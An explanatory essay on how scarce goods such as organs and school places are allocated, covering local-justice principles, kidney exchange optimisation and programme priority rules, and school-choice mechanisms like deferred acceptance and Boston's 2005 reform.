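# Should AI Systems Be Trusted to Allocate Scarce Goods Among People?

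## What has to be decided when a scarce good is shared out?

A good is scarce when more people have a claim to it than can receive it, so somebody has to decide who goes without. Examples include donor kidneys, places at sought-after schools, intensive care beds and subsidised flats. Hospitals, school boards, housing offices and draft boards have made such decisions for generations. Most of them use an allocation rule, a stated procedure that turns facts about people into a decision about who receives the good. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, lists housing for homeless people, organs for transplantation and donated food among the goods that institutions now allocate with the help of artificial intelligence.

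In *Local Justice* (1992), the political theorist Jon Elster compared how colleges choose students, hospitals choose transplant patients, firms choose whom to lay off and armies choose whom to draft. Scholars have called the subject "local justice" ever since. In *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022) explain that it is local in two ways, because relatively independent institutions each settle their own problem and because their answers vary by sector. Few people see a contradiction when a hospital gives priority to the sickest patients and a nearby university to the strongest applicants. Das points to a weakness in this arrangement, since decisions that each look just on their own terms can together disadvantage one group.

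The tasks also differ in kind. The economist Alvin Roth (1993), in his review of *Local Justice*, sets out Elster's division. In selection, an institution ranks people and works down the list until the good runs out. In admission, it accepts everyone who meets a threshold. In placement, it matches people to units that differ, such as particular schools. In all three, the allocation rule takes the supply as given, so improving the rule can't settle whether a city should build more flats, which is a separate and often more important question.

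### Why not sell to the highest bidder?

Most things in short supply go to whoever pays most. According to a Cato Institute book review, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi gives two reasons for exempting some goods from this rule. One is unequal wealth. If hospitals sold organs, poor patients could not afford them, and the people eager to sell their organs would be poor. The other is that people take offence at an open price on life or limb, which Calabresi counts as a real harm.

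Not everyone accepts this. Iran has a market in kidneys, and the American judge Richard Posner, quoted in The New York Review of Books, has written that "a market in kidneys should be permitted", since he finds no rational basis for the repugnance. This answers the objection about offence but not the one about wealth. A public body could buy the kidneys and give them to patients free of charge, but it would then need some rule other than price for choosing the patients.

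Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt had taken a gloomier view in *Tragic Choices* (1978). According to Kirkus Reviews, they argued that markets, accountable political bodies, lotteries and custom all prove untenable, so societies mix them and then move in cycles, as people appeal to a value the current method neglects, win a reform, and see others challenge it. If that is right, no allocation rule is final, and anyone who builds one into software should expect to change it.

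### The main principles

Many people first think of allocating a scarce good by need, but "need" can mean two things. In *Taming Chance*, Elster (1987) distinguishes giving the good to whoever is worst off now from giving it to whoever would gain most from it. These can conflict, because a person can be so badly off that the good would help only a little. According to *Jon Elster und das Problem lokaler Gerechtigkeit* (Pies and Viebranz, 2007), his later work reserves "need" for being worst off and treats the size of the gain as a matter of efficiency.

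Even the narrower reading is open to dispute. Transplant services have long given livers and hearts to the sickest patients. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, object that a patient whose liver disease progresses slowly may later be worse off than today's sickest patient is now, and that with livers always in short supply, one may not be available then. They prefer to consider how many years a person has already lived, which favours the young. Officials face the same difficulty in practice. In *There for the safety net, not the dreams*, an interview study of people who allocate social care in Dutch municipalities, many participants wanted to put those with the greatest need first but struggled to say who they were.

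An institution that allocates a good by expected benefit first has to choose which benefit to measure. Elster, quoted by Pies and Viebranz, gives the example of kidney transplants. Transplant doctors take efficiency to mean the smallest chance of rejection. A service that wanted the most years of life off dialysis would favour young patients, and one that wanted the cheapest treatment would favour patients able to return to paid work. Persad and colleagues add the choice between saving one 20-year-old with 60 years left to live and saving three 70-year-olds with ten years left each. Saving the 20-year-old saves more years of life, while saving the 70-year-olds saves more lives. The quantity that an institution tries to maximise is its objective.

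A lottery gives equal chances where equal shares are impossible. It is quick, needs little information and is hard to corrupt. Elster adds that comparing needs finely can take more effort than it is worth, and that patients may die while a committee deliberates. Critics call the practice an abdication of moral responsibility, and Persad and colleagues think it plainly wrong to toss a coin between a patient who would gain 40 years of life and one who would gain four months. In one compromise, West German medical schools once scored applicants and then drew lots, with each applicant's chance proportional to their score.

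Allocating by waiting time, like a lottery, ignores most differences between people, but it is easier to exploit. Well-off American patients have joined several transplant lists at once. Roth reports that doctors put fetuses on the waiting list so that the fetuses would build up time and gain priority, until the transplant authorities revised the rules.

A scarce good can be shared out by desert, which depends on what a person has done, or by usefulness to others, which depends on what a person is expected to do. A transplant service goes by desert when it gives priority to people who once donated an organ. The American army went by usefulness during the Second World War when it gave scarce penicillin to soldiers with venereal disease ahead of soldiers hurt in battle, because it wanted men fit for combat. The usual modern example of usefulness is giving flu vaccine first to the workers who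 make it.

Persad and colleagues call an allocation principle insufficient if it leaves out something that matters morally, and flawed if it lets in something that does not. An institution can repair an insufficient principle by adding others to it, but a flawed one undermines any combination. They count lotteries and expected benefit as insufficient, and waiting time and sickest-first as flawed. Their judgment that the last two are flawed is contentious. *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic* reports survey experiments in which participants generally supported both maximizing total benefit and giving priority to the worst off. When resources were scarce, they rated the seriousness of a patient's condition above every other principle.

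### One liver, three patients

Suppose a hospital has one donor liver and three patients who could use it. The numbers are invented.

| Patient | Years of life expected without the liver | Years expected with it | Years gained | Years on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Karl | 3 | 15 | 12 | 2 |
| Dora | 6 | 16 | 10 | 5 |

Ines gets the liver if it is allocated by need, because she will otherwise die within months. Karl gets it if it is allocated by expected benefit, and Dora gets it if it is allocated by waiting time. A lottery gives each of them one chance in three, with an average gain of just under nine years, compared with Karl's twelve. Das distinguishes giving a good to whoever gains most from giving it to whoever ends up best off, as selective schools often do. Dora would also get the liver under the second rule, because she would end up with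 16 years to Karl's 15, although the liver adds less to her life than to his.

Few institutions rely on one principle alone. "Mixed principles is the virtually exceptionless rule in local justice," Elster wrote. Institutions commonly combine principles in a priority score, a number that fixes each person's place in the order. If the hospital gives one point for each year gained and half a point for each year waited, Karl has 13 points, Dora 12.5 and Ines 4.5. If it gives a full point for each year waited, Dora leads Karl by 15 to 14; she overtakes him once a year of waiting is worth more than two-thirds of a point. If the hospital also adds 12 points for anyone likely to die within a year, Ines comes first with 17.

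The hospital changed only the weights between those versions, not any medical fact, and medicine cannot determine what the weights should be. More thought may not settle them either. *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* argues that the relevant values sometimes do not determine a best distribution.

Choosing the form of the score is also a judgement. In a sum such as ax + by, where x and y are a person's marks on two criteria and a and b are the weights, an extra mark on x always makes up for the same shortfall on y. In a product such as x^a · y^(1−a), with a between 0 and 1, the shortfall it makes up for depends on the person's existing marks on both criteria. Elster gives the example of a firm that weighs ability against number of children when it lays people off. If the firm thinks a first child should count for more than a tenth, it cannot express this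 by adding the same number of points for each child.

Persad and colleagues recommend their own mixture of principles, the "complete lives system". It gives the best chances to people aged roughly 15 to 40, considers prognosis and the number of lives saved, uses lots to choose between near-equals, and counts usefulness only in public health emergencies. They stress that it is a framework and "not an algorithm", so somebody would have to set its numerical values before a computer could apply it.

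### Four jobs, and who does them

Any allocation system involves four jobs. The first is setting the rule, which includes filling in the numbers. The others are measuring people, computing the assignment and hearing challenges from those who think the result is wrong.

It helps to keep these separate because each can fail on its own. In the version of the score where Karl leads Dora by half a point, if the doctors have underestimated Dora's gain by a single year, the liver goes to the wrong patient, even though the rule is what the hospital intended and the arithmetic is correct. Kuppler and colleagues make the same distinction between a prediction step, which estimates some fact about a person, and a decision step, which turns the estimate into a yes or no. In their example, a bank lends to the applicants most likely to repay. The rule may be defensible, but the bank may still treat women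 unfairly because its model underestimates how often they repay.

The prediction step seems to leave more room for moral debate than they claim, because someone has to choose the target variable, the measurable outcome that a model estimates. A housing office that ranks people by a vulnerability score will help different people from one that ranks them by their predicted chance of staying housed, and we can't tell from accuracy alone which office chose well.

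Computers play the largest role in computing the assignment, which they can do in seconds and a committee could not do by hand. People and computers share the measuring. Transplant services use a formula, the MELD score, to express how severe a patient's liver disease is, and the New Zealand government has used past data on families to identify newborn children at high risk of maltreatment for preventive help. People still mostly set the rule, although researchers have built systems that turn the judgements of the public or of experts into an objective. Complaints officers, appeal panels and courts hear most challenges.

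### Four kinds of software

"AI" and "algorithm" cover programs that work in very different ways. In the simplest, a programmer writes out every step as a fixed rule, as with the priority score above, and the same facts always give the same answer. A critic with access to the code can find the line that causes a harmful result.

An optimiser searches for the assignment that best meets an objective within a set of constraints. Institutions need one when choices interact, because an organ given to one patient is unavailable to the next. Ten patients and ten different organs can be matched one to one in 3,628,800 ways. Several of these matchings may score equally well on the objective, so the system also needs a way to break ties, which can matter a great deal to the people affected.

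A predictive model finds a pattern in records of past cases that links known facts about people to the target variable, then applies that pattern to someone new. Expected benefit is hard to predict because it is the difference between how a person would fare with the good and without it, and the records show only one of these outcomes for each person. Das warns that records may be especially thin for kinds of people who seldom received the service in the past.

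A language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text to produce text. A doctor could describe Ines, Karl and Dora to one in ordinary words and ask who should have the liver. The model would probably choose one of them and give some reasons. But unless the doctor supplied a rule, nobody would have written down how much a year of waiting should count.

### Compared with what?

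Trusting a system with one of the four jobs means relying on its results without redoing the work, and that trust is well placed only if the system does the job dependably. Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds people, and someone can decide well without that right. (Persad and colleagues use the word for something closer to public acceptance.) Contestability is an affected person's real ability to learn of a decision, dispute it and get it changed. Value aggregation means combining many people's differing values into one rule, such as a single figure for a year of waiting.

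On all of these counts, AI systems should be compared with the people who allocate scarce goods now, whose record is poor in places. In the 1960s a committee in Seattle chose who would get scarce dialysis machines partly by social worth, and it favoured parents and churchgoers. In the 1920s Yale cut its intake of Jewish students with rules that looked neutral, such as a preference for geographical diversity. Some American transplant centres have misrepresented how ill their patients were to get them organs, and others have quietly kept old or very ill people off lists that were supposed to be first-come, first-served. Elster wrote that the history of local justice "is filled with scandals", and listed discrimination, waste, bribes and caprice among the causes.

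These are only the cases that came to light, so they show how human discretion can go wrong but give little evidence of how often it does. A computer would have done no better in some of them. A program that awarded points for waiting time would have credited the fetuses just as the clerks did, and a model that learns from a biased committee's records can reproduce the bias. Discretion can also be useful. Pies and Viebranz note that institutions often combine a points system with some freedom for officials to handle cases that do not fit it, which amounts to a human override.

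Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, offers a reason for delegation unrelated to accuracy. A doctor who can save only one of two patients wrongs nobody but may still feel burdened by the other's death for years, and a machine could sometimes relieve the doctor of that burden. He claims this only for some cases and concedes that people who always hand over hard choices may lose the ability to make them. In the liver example, the burden would shrink, but some of it would also move to someone else, since somebody chose Karl by deciding that a year of waiting was worth half a point.

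A fair trial of software in a transplant unit would therefore compare the software's decisions with the unit's own, for the same patients and with the same incomplete records. It would record how many mistakes each made and which patients were affected. It would also record what happened when patients complained, because a program that makes fewer mistakes than the old committee could still leave people worse off if the committee used to reopen cases and nobody does now.

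## How does a kidney exchange algorithm choose who is matched?

Roughly a third of kidney patients with a willing living donor cannot take that donor's kidney because their body would reject it, according to *Novel Allocation Strategies Can Boost Kidney Exchange Programs* (Klaassen, de Klerk and colleagues, 2026). Sometimes their blood groups are incompatible. A group O kidney suits anyone, an A kidney suits A and AB patients, a B kidney suits B and AB patients, and an AB kidney suits only AB patients, so an O patient needs an O donor. In other cases the patient has antibodies against the donor's tissue, often because of a pregnancy or an earlier transplant. Doctors express this sensitisation as the percentage of donors the antibodies rule out, so a patient at 95% can accept about one donor in twenty.

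A kidney exchange lets these patients trade donors. A donor gives a kidney only if their own patient receives one, so the choice of matches also determines how many kidneys are available. In the case of Ines, Karl and Dora, the hospital had one liver whatever it decided.

### Pairs, cycles and chains

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard model, a compatibility graph. Each point in the graph is a patient and their donor. An arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give to the second pair's patient. A closed loop of arrows is called a cycle, and every patient in it can receive a kidney from the previous pair's donor.

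Exchanges usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs, because hospitals try to perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time and even a three-way cycle needs six. If the operations were spread out, a donor whose own patient already had a kidney could back out, leaving another patient without a kidney even though that patient's donor had already given one. OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019), a policy notice from the American public transplant network, calls such a patient an "orphan candidate" and awards them 1,000,000 priority points, enough to outrank everyone else.

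Chains can run longer. An altruistic donor, who has no particular patient in mind, gives to the patient in one pair, that pair's donor gives to the next patient, and so on. The last donor gives to someone on the ordinary waiting list or waits to continue the chain later. If a donor backs out, the next patient misses that transplant but still has their own donor to trade, so the operations need not be simultaneous. In the UK, 83 altruistic donors made 119 transplants possible in 2022/23, according to *Landscape of current practices and future perspectives in living donor kidney donation* (Kousios, Baas and colleagues, 2026).

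### The calculation

Let c stand for any permitted cycle or chain. Give it a weight w_c, the sum of the weights of the transplants in it, and a variable x_c, which is 1 if the exchange uses it and 0 if not. The solver then has this task:

A kidney exchange algorithm matches patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor. It looks for cycles, in which each pair's donor gives a kidney to the next pair's patient and the last donor gives to the first patient, and chains, which start with a donor who has no paired patient. Each possible cycle or chain is given a numerical weight. The algorithm chooses the combination with the highest total weight in which no pair appears more than once.

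The constraint stops the solver from using any pair twice, because no donor can give two kidneys. If every transplant has a weight of 1, the solver picks the set of matches with the most transplants. If the weights differ, some transplants count for more than others.

This is an integer program, so called because its variables must be whole numbers. If an exchange allowed only two-way swaps, a method that Jack Edmonds published in 1965 would solve it quickly. Allowing three-way cycles as well makes the problem NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of pairs. A pool of 250 pairs can contain about five million three-way cycles, and choosing one rules out every other cycle that shares a pair with it.

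*A Comprehensive Review of Strategies to Advance Kidney Exchange Programs* (Van de Laar, de Heus and colleagues, 2026) traces kidney exchange to a 1986 proposal by the surgeon Felix Rapaport, followed by a South Korean programme in 1991 and the first national programme, in the Netherlands, in 2003. Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver applied economics to the problem in 2004, analysing the exchange as a market without money. In 2007, David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm presented the first solver that could handle a pool of national size.

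Their solver used branch and price, a technique that avoids listing every cycle. It starts with a small set of cycles and temporarily allows fractions, so that x_c can be one half. Solving this easier problem gives each pair a value, roughly the amount by which the total depends on that pair. The solver then adds cycles whose weight exceeds the combined values of their pairs, until no such cycles remain outside the set. If some x_c is still a fraction, it splits the problem into two versions, one that includes that cycle and one that excludes it, and repeats the process. The result is provably the best for the given weights. Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026), in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, report that Sandholm's solver has been in live use since 2010.

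### Three transplants or two?

Freedman and colleagues give an example with four pairs and only one group O donor. The patient and donor in pair 1 have compatible blood groups, so the patient must be in the pool because of antibodies.

| Pair | Patient | Donor | Three-way cycle | Two-way swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | O | Receives from pair 3 | Receives from pair 4 |
| 2 | O | A | Receives from pair 1 | No transplant |
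| 3 | A | AB | Receives from pair 2 | No transplant |
| 4 | O | AB | No transplant | Receives from pair 1 |

Patient 1 gets a kidney either way, so the choice is between giving kidneys to patients 2 and 3 or giving one to patient 4. A solver that gives every transplant a weight of 1 must choose the three-way cycle. Freedman and colleagues' algorithm also always chooses it, whatever else is true of the patients.

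This is a moral choice, though most people would probably agree with it. It treats each transplant as equally valuable and ignores how likely each patient is to get another chance. Patient 4 needs an O donor and can offer only an AB kidney, which very few people can use. In the Dutch programme, 1% of the incompatible pairs between 2018 and 2023 had an AB patient. Patients 2 and 3 have donors who are easier to place, or need kidneys that are easier to find. If both would be matched in the next run anyway, the two-way swap could produce more transplants over the year. But nobody can promise them a next run, and waiting on dialysis is dangerous.

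The conflict comes from the three-way cycle. Where an exchange allows only two-way swaps, giving a particular patient priority never reduces the number of transplants, provided that some swap could include them. If a set of swaps includes that patient but is not the largest possible, the solver can enlarge it by rearranging partners, without dropping anyone already matched. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver built on this property in *Pairwise Kidney Exchange* (2005). If the example allowed only two-way swaps, pair 1 could swap with any one of the other three pairs for two transplants, so choosing patient 4 would not reduce the total. Longer cycles allow more transplants, but giving a patient priority can then reduce the number.

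Solvers also have to break ties. If one pair has an A patient and a B donor, and two other pairs each have a B patient and an A donor, one of the two B patients must go without. Both solutions have two transplants, and which one comes out, Freedman and colleagues note, depends on details of the solver. This is a problem for a common description of these systems. The journalist Corinne Purtill, whom Roth quotes in *Kidney exchange and computation* (2018), wrote that machines do not decide which kidneys go where and that "humans do that". People do choose the objective. But where it leaves a tie, nobody has made the judgement that separates the two B patients. (Freedman and colleagues' own remedy was to take tie-breaking weights from a public survey.)

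### What programmes put first

The American public programme gives each possible set of transplants a single points total and chooses the set with the highest. Under the points table it adopted in 2019, each transplant starts with 100 points and earns more for features that make a patient hard to match. In the four-pair example, blood-group points bring the three-way cycle to 1,175 and the two-way swap to 800. If patient 4's antibodies ruled out 95% of donors, the swap would gain 500 points, bringing it to 1,300, and the programme would choose it even though it produces one fewer transplant.

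Waiting would rarely have this effect. A day on the list earns 0.07 points, so patient 4 would need nearly 15 years to make up the difference. A patient with a sensitisation score of 100% gets 2,000 points, as many as 78 years of waiting would earn.

The UK ranks its objectives instead, using each one only to break ties on those before it. The first objective in the British transplant service's policy, *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (NHSBT, 2026), is to maximise the number of two-way exchanges, including any three-way exchange that contains a two-way exchange. The second is to maximise the total number of transplants. The third is to minimise the number of three-way exchanges, and the fourth is to maximise how many of those contain a two-way exchange. A priority score applies only at the fifth step. Patients get 50 points for each earlier quarterly run they have taken part in and up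 to 50 for sensitisation, so complete sensitisation counts as much as three months of waiting.

Two-way exchanges come first because planned transplants often fall through. A final blood test may reveal a reaction, or someone may fall ill. Gauntt and Toll (2022) report in *A Decennial Summary of the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program* that only about 10% of matches in the American public programme had succeeded since 2016. Suppose that each transplant has an independent chance p of going ahead and that one failure ends the whole cycle. A three-way cycle then yields 3p³ transplants on average and a two-way swap yields 2p², so the longer cycle is better only if p is above two-thirds. If p is one half, the three-way cycle yields 0.375 transplants on average and the two-way swap yields 0.5. A three-way exchange that contains a two-way swap is safer, because those two pairs can still go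 ahead if the third drops out.

Sandholm has been working on a solver that includes such probabilities directly. Ramesh and colleagues write that it roughly doubled successful matches in simulations, though no exchange uses it yet.

The Dutch programme is changing the order of its matching priorities. Under the old rule, it maximises total transplants first and then prefers identical blood groups. The new rule puts "selected highly immunised patients" first and total transplants second. These patients have antibodies against at least 85% of donors, have spent at least two years on dialysis, and have either found no match through a special European scheme or been refused entry to it.

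| Programme | First objective | Choice among the four pairs |
|---|---|---|
| US, public | Highest total of points | Three-way, unless patient 4 is sensitised to 95% of donors or more |
| UK | Most two-way exchanges, including those inside three-way ones | Three-way if pair 1 could also swap directly with pair 2 or 3; otherwise two-way |
| Netherlands, old | Most transplants | Three-way |
| Netherlands, new | Most transplants for selected highly immunised patients | Two-way if patient 4 alone is in that group and all blood groups must be compatible |

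So four defensible rules can produce different matches from the same four pairs. The British rule can result in one fewer transplant for the sake of reliability, and the American and new Dutch rules can do so for the sake of fairness to people who are hard to match.

These programmes vary widely in size. The *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, by Lentine, Smith and colleagues, lists 6,419 living-donor kidney transplants in the US in 2024, of which 23.4%, or about 1,500, came through exchanges. Few of those went through the public programme, which arranged 366 in its first ten years. In the UK, the national scheme accounted for about 18% of living-donor kidney transplants in 2023. The Dutch programme arranged 152 transplants between 2018 and 2023, roughly 25 a year.

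### What does priority cost?

An optimiser that only counts transplants has fewer ways to include hard-to-match patients because they appear in fewer cycles. As easier pairs find matches and leave, these patients accumulate in the pool. Group O patients are the largest such group. O donors can usually give directly to their intended recipient, so they seldom need an exchange. In the Dutch pool, 62% of patients in incompatible pairs were group O, but only 24% of donors were. The programme found transplants for 19% of O patients and 47% of other patients. Among the selected highly immunised patients, it found transplants for 9%.

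Klaassen and colleagues tested the new Dutch rule by simulation. They drew patients and donors at random from real records, simulated six years of quarterly matching rounds, and repeated this 30 times for each rule. Under the new rule, the share of patients who got a transplant rose from 33% to 60% among long-waiting patients (two years or more on dialysis) and from 26% to 49% among selected highly immunised patients. It also rose from 49% to 55% among regular patients, who belong to no hard-to-match group.

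But the new rule makes two changes at once. It gives priority to the selected highly immunised patients, and it lets them and the long-waiting patients accept a kidney from a donor with an incompatible blood group if their antibodies against that blood group are weak enough to treat. The median numbers of transplants show how much the results depend on the second change.

| Patients in incompatible pairs | Old rule | New rule | Of these, across blood groups |
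|---|---|---|---|
| Long-waiting | 30 | 55 | 38 |
| Selected highly immunised | 14 | 26 | 10 |
| Other highly immunised | 16 | 16 | None allowed |
| Regular | 145 | 159 | None allowed |

Long-waiting patients receive no priority in the first objective, and time on dialysis comes last in the new order, so their gain must come almost entirely from crossing blood groups. The percentages don't show that they received fewer compatible kidneys. Subtracting 38 from 55 leaves about 17 transplants with a compatible blood group, down from 30, while regular patients gained 14. In effect, long-waiting patients accepted more difficult transplants, which left more compatible kidneys for others. A transplant across blood groups needs extra treatment and gives slightly worse results than a compatible one. It is still better than staying on dialysis, but some of these patients would have received a compatible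 kidney under the old rule.

Among the selected highly immunised patients, compatible transplants rose only from 14 to about 16. Priority may have helped these patients more than this suggests, since without it they might have lost compatible kidneys, as the long-waiting group did. Klaassen and colleagues did not simulate priority alone, so their results cannot show how much of the gain came from each of the two changes.

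The four pairs show how much transplanting across blood groups can help. If patient 4 could accept an AB kidney, pair 1 could give to pair 2, pair 2 to pair 3, pair 3 to pair 4 and pair 4 to pair 1, so all four patients would get a transplant. Loosening a medical constraint in this way adds new solutions, while changing priorities only affects which of the available solutions the solver picks.

The effect of priority is easier to see at the ends of chains, where the last kidney goes to the ordinary waiting list. Both rules produced 25 such kidneys. Selected highly immunised patients on the list received 10 of them under the old rule and all 25 under the new one, while long-waiting patients received eight under the old rule and none under the new one. Only two of the 25 kidneys allocated under the new rule crossed blood groups. Because the supply was fixed, each kidney that a patient received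 through priority would otherwise have gone to someone else.

Giving priority to hard-to-match patients seems to have a smaller downside within the exchange. Klaassen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which priority for highly sensitised patients did not reduce transplants for regular ones, and a Dutch pilot in one hospital helped hard-to-match groups without lowering the total number of transplants. However, priority points cannot help a patient who has no suitable donor in the pool. In one American simulation, patients with antibodies against more than 98% of donors still lagged behind other sensitised patients despite their extra points.

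The Dutch percentages are more useful for comparing rules than for forecasting transplant rates. In the simulation, 44% of incompatible pairs received transplants under the old rule, compared with 29% in the real programme. The simulation also kept pairs with mismatched blood groups waiting in the exchange indefinitely, while in practice such pairs have a direct transplant after one or two runs without a match. Some of the extra transplants would therefore have happened anyway, outside the exchange.

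### Why did so few people object?

Kidney exchange algorithms have caused little public conflict compared with other algorithms that allocate scarce goods. One likely reason is that patients gain by joining, and a pair that finds no match keeps its donor, who gives nothing up. Almost everyone also wants more transplants. Doctors have a limited override as well. They can refuse a match that looks wrong for their patient, but they cannot redirect the kidney to someone they think more deserving. In Spain and Italy, clinicians have more control because they often choose from a ranked list of solutions.

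The objections that did arise mostly concerned donation itself rather than who set the algorithm's weights. As of April 2026, Germany still banned paired exchange over fears of trafficking, coercion and donors backing out, though it was preparing a law to permit it. A scheme to match patients from poorer countries with patients from rich ones set off a fierce argument about exploitation.

Openness does not seem essential to this acceptance. The British order of objectives is public in full detail, but van de Laar and colleagues found that detailed specifications for the large American systems are not consistently available, which limits outside checks on how they trade one patient's chances against another's. Even so, the private National Kidney Registry counted 1,744 transplants in 2024 and expected to handle about 30% of all American living-donor kidney transplants in 2025. (Its count exceeds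 the official total for exchanges, so it presumably includes other kinds of donation.) Patients evidently join without seeing the rule, which fits the idea that they join because they expect to gain.

Acceptance of a matching rule is poor evidence that the rule is fair, because a patient who loses a tie, or whose cycle scores slightly too low, learns only that no match was found. Purtill reported that hospitals and exchanges were wary of how patients would understand the role of algorithms, given how little the public knew about artificial intelligence. The lack of objections may be partly because few people knew there was anything to object to.

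Competition between registries gives them some reason to treat hospitals well, because a hospital that dislikes one registry's rule can send its pairs to another. But it also splits the pool of pairs. Van de Laar and colleagues cite simulations in which extra pairs raised match rates sharply until a programme received somewhere between 350 and 700 new pairs a year, whereas the American public programme averaged 249 new candidates. Patients who need a rare donor have the most to lose from the split, because that donor may be registered with another registry.

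Private registries also offer vouchers, which let someone donate a kidney now so that a named relative gets priority later. No systematic breaches of this promise are known, and existing schemes have contracts meant to protect it if the organisation fails. Still, a voucher shifts priority towards people with a relative able to donate, and a private body decides how much that should count.

Everyone who joins a kidney exchange may gain, but patients with no donor of their own cannot join and depend on the waiting list. Black patients made up 30.5% of adults on the American kidney waiting list at the end of 2024 but only 13% of those who received a kidney from a living donor. An exchange can take kidneys away from the list. When a group O altruistic donor starts a chain instead of giving to the list, the kidney that reaches the list at the end of the chain is usually A or B. In the simulation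 of the old Dutch rule, 25 altruistic donors started chains, and the median number of final kidneys that went to group O patients on the waiting list was zero.

The British scheme partly guards against this. Before its January and July runs, but not its April and October runs, it offers altruistic donors' kidneys to matching patients in the highest-priority tier of the waiting list. A doctor who thinks the scheme treats a patient unfairly can ask a panel for an exemption and appeal if the panel refuses, but the policy gives patients no way to apply for one themselves.

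## How do algorithms assign school places, and why do some lose public support?

Kidney exchanges match people mainly on medical facts, which doctors can measure. A school district also needs to know which schools each family wants, and under some assignment rules families do better by hiding their true preferences. Alvin Roth and Tayfun Sönmez, who also helped design kidney exchange, are among the economists who have worked on this problem since the early 2000s.

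Typically, each family ranks schools by preference, and district officials rank children for each school, for example by giving priority to siblings of current pupils or children who live nearby. A computer program then uses both sets of rankings to assign places.

### Deferred acceptance, round by round

The best-known way to combine children's lists of schools with schools' priorities is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In each round, every child without a place applies to the next school on their list. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the others. A child may lose a provisional place in a later round if someone with higher priority applies, so places become final only when the rejections stop.

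Take three students and three schools with one seat each.

| Student | Preferences | School | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | s2, s1, s3 | s1 | i1, i3, i2 |
| i2 | s1, s2, s3 | s2 | i2, i1, i3 |
| i3 | s1, s2, s3 | s3 | i2, i1, i3 |

The program needs five rounds.

| Round | Applications | Rejected | Places held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i1 to s2; i2 and i3 to s1 | i2 | i1 at s2, i3 at s1 |
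| 2 | i2 to s2 | i1 | i2 at s2, i3 at s1 |
| 3 | i1 to s1 | i3 | i1 at s1, i2 at s2 |
| 4 | i3 to s2 | i3 | i1 at s1, i2 at s2 |
| 5 | i3 to s3 | Nobody | i1 at s1, i2 at s2, i3 at s3 |

Students i1 and i2 each get their second choice, but if they swapped schools, both would have their first choice and i3 would still be at s3. An assignment is efficient if no change could make one student better off without making another worse off, so this one is inefficient.

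Student i3 would object to the swap, because i3 also wants s1 and has priority over i2 there. An assignment is stable if no student would rather attend a school that has an empty seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. Deferred acceptance always gives a stable result. Of the six ways to place these three students, only the one it produces is stable, so no rule could be both stable and efficient here.

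Deferred acceptance is also strategy-proof, which means no child can get a better school by submitting a false list. Being rejected by a popular school doesn't hurt a child's chances at the next one, because the child's priority there stays the same.

If a district ran deferred acceptance and then carried out any swaps that both students wanted, it would reward lying. Suppose that student i1 really prefers school s2, then s3, then s1. With an honest list, i1 gets s3. If i1 falsely ranks s1 second, deferred acceptance places i1 at s1, and i1 then gets s2 by swapping with i2.

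A different rule, top trading cycles, lets children trade their priorities. Each child points to their favourite school, and each school points to the child with the highest priority there. Here i1 points to s2, s2 to i2, i2 to s1 and s1 back to i1, so i1 and i2 get their first choices and i3 gets s3. This rule is strategy-proof and efficient but not stable. As with the impossibility theorems about voting, no rule can guarantee all three properties, and the choice between rules depends on what a priority is for. If i1 has priority at s1 because an older sister goes there, it's hard to see why i1 should be able to pass that advantage to i2 when i3 has higher priority there than i2.

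### Why Boston changed its rule

Until 2005 Boston used a simpler method that made places final in every round. Each school first admitted children who had ranked it first, in order of priority. It considered children who had ranked it second only if seats were left, then those who had ranked it third, and so on.

With the same three students, i1 gets s2 and i3 gets s1 immediately. When s1 rejects i2, s2 is already full, so i2 goes to s3 despite having the highest priority at s2. i2 would have got into s2 by ranking it first. In *The Boston Public School Match*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues explain that ranking a popular school first is risky, because if a child doesn't get in, other children may already have filled the schools that child ranked lower.

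In 2003, *School Choice*, by Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, identified serious shortcomings in the school assignment plans used by Boston, Columbus, Minneapolis and Seattle, and proposed deferred acceptance and top trading cycles as replacements. A Boston Globe reporter read about the work and contacted the economists, and the newspaper reported how tricky Boston's system was for parents.

Some Boston parents knew to rank schools strategically. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez) quotes advice circulating among them to pair a popular first choice with a less popular "safe" second choice. Other families listed one oversubscribed school after another. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) found both patterns in the city's records. Many of the children left without a place could have got into a school on their list if their parents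 had ranked the schools in a different order.

*Leveling the Playing Field* proves that when some families are honest and others choose their best strategy, the old mechanism works as if the honest families had lost priority to the strategic ones. Strategic families do at least as well as they would under deferred acceptance if they settle on the outcome that is best for them.

Honest families do not always lose, however. In the example, i1 and i3 both submit honest lists and get their first choice, at the expense of i2. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) proves that in large districts where many children share the same priority, many honest and many strategic students prefer the old mechanism, and many of both prefer deferred acceptance. Equal access is therefore a stronger argument for reform than the claim that honest families as a group would get better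 schools. Under deferred acceptance, a parent with no time to study other people's applications can fill in the form as well as anyone else.

That argument was critical to Boston's decision, according to Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues. In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to adopt deferred acceptance.

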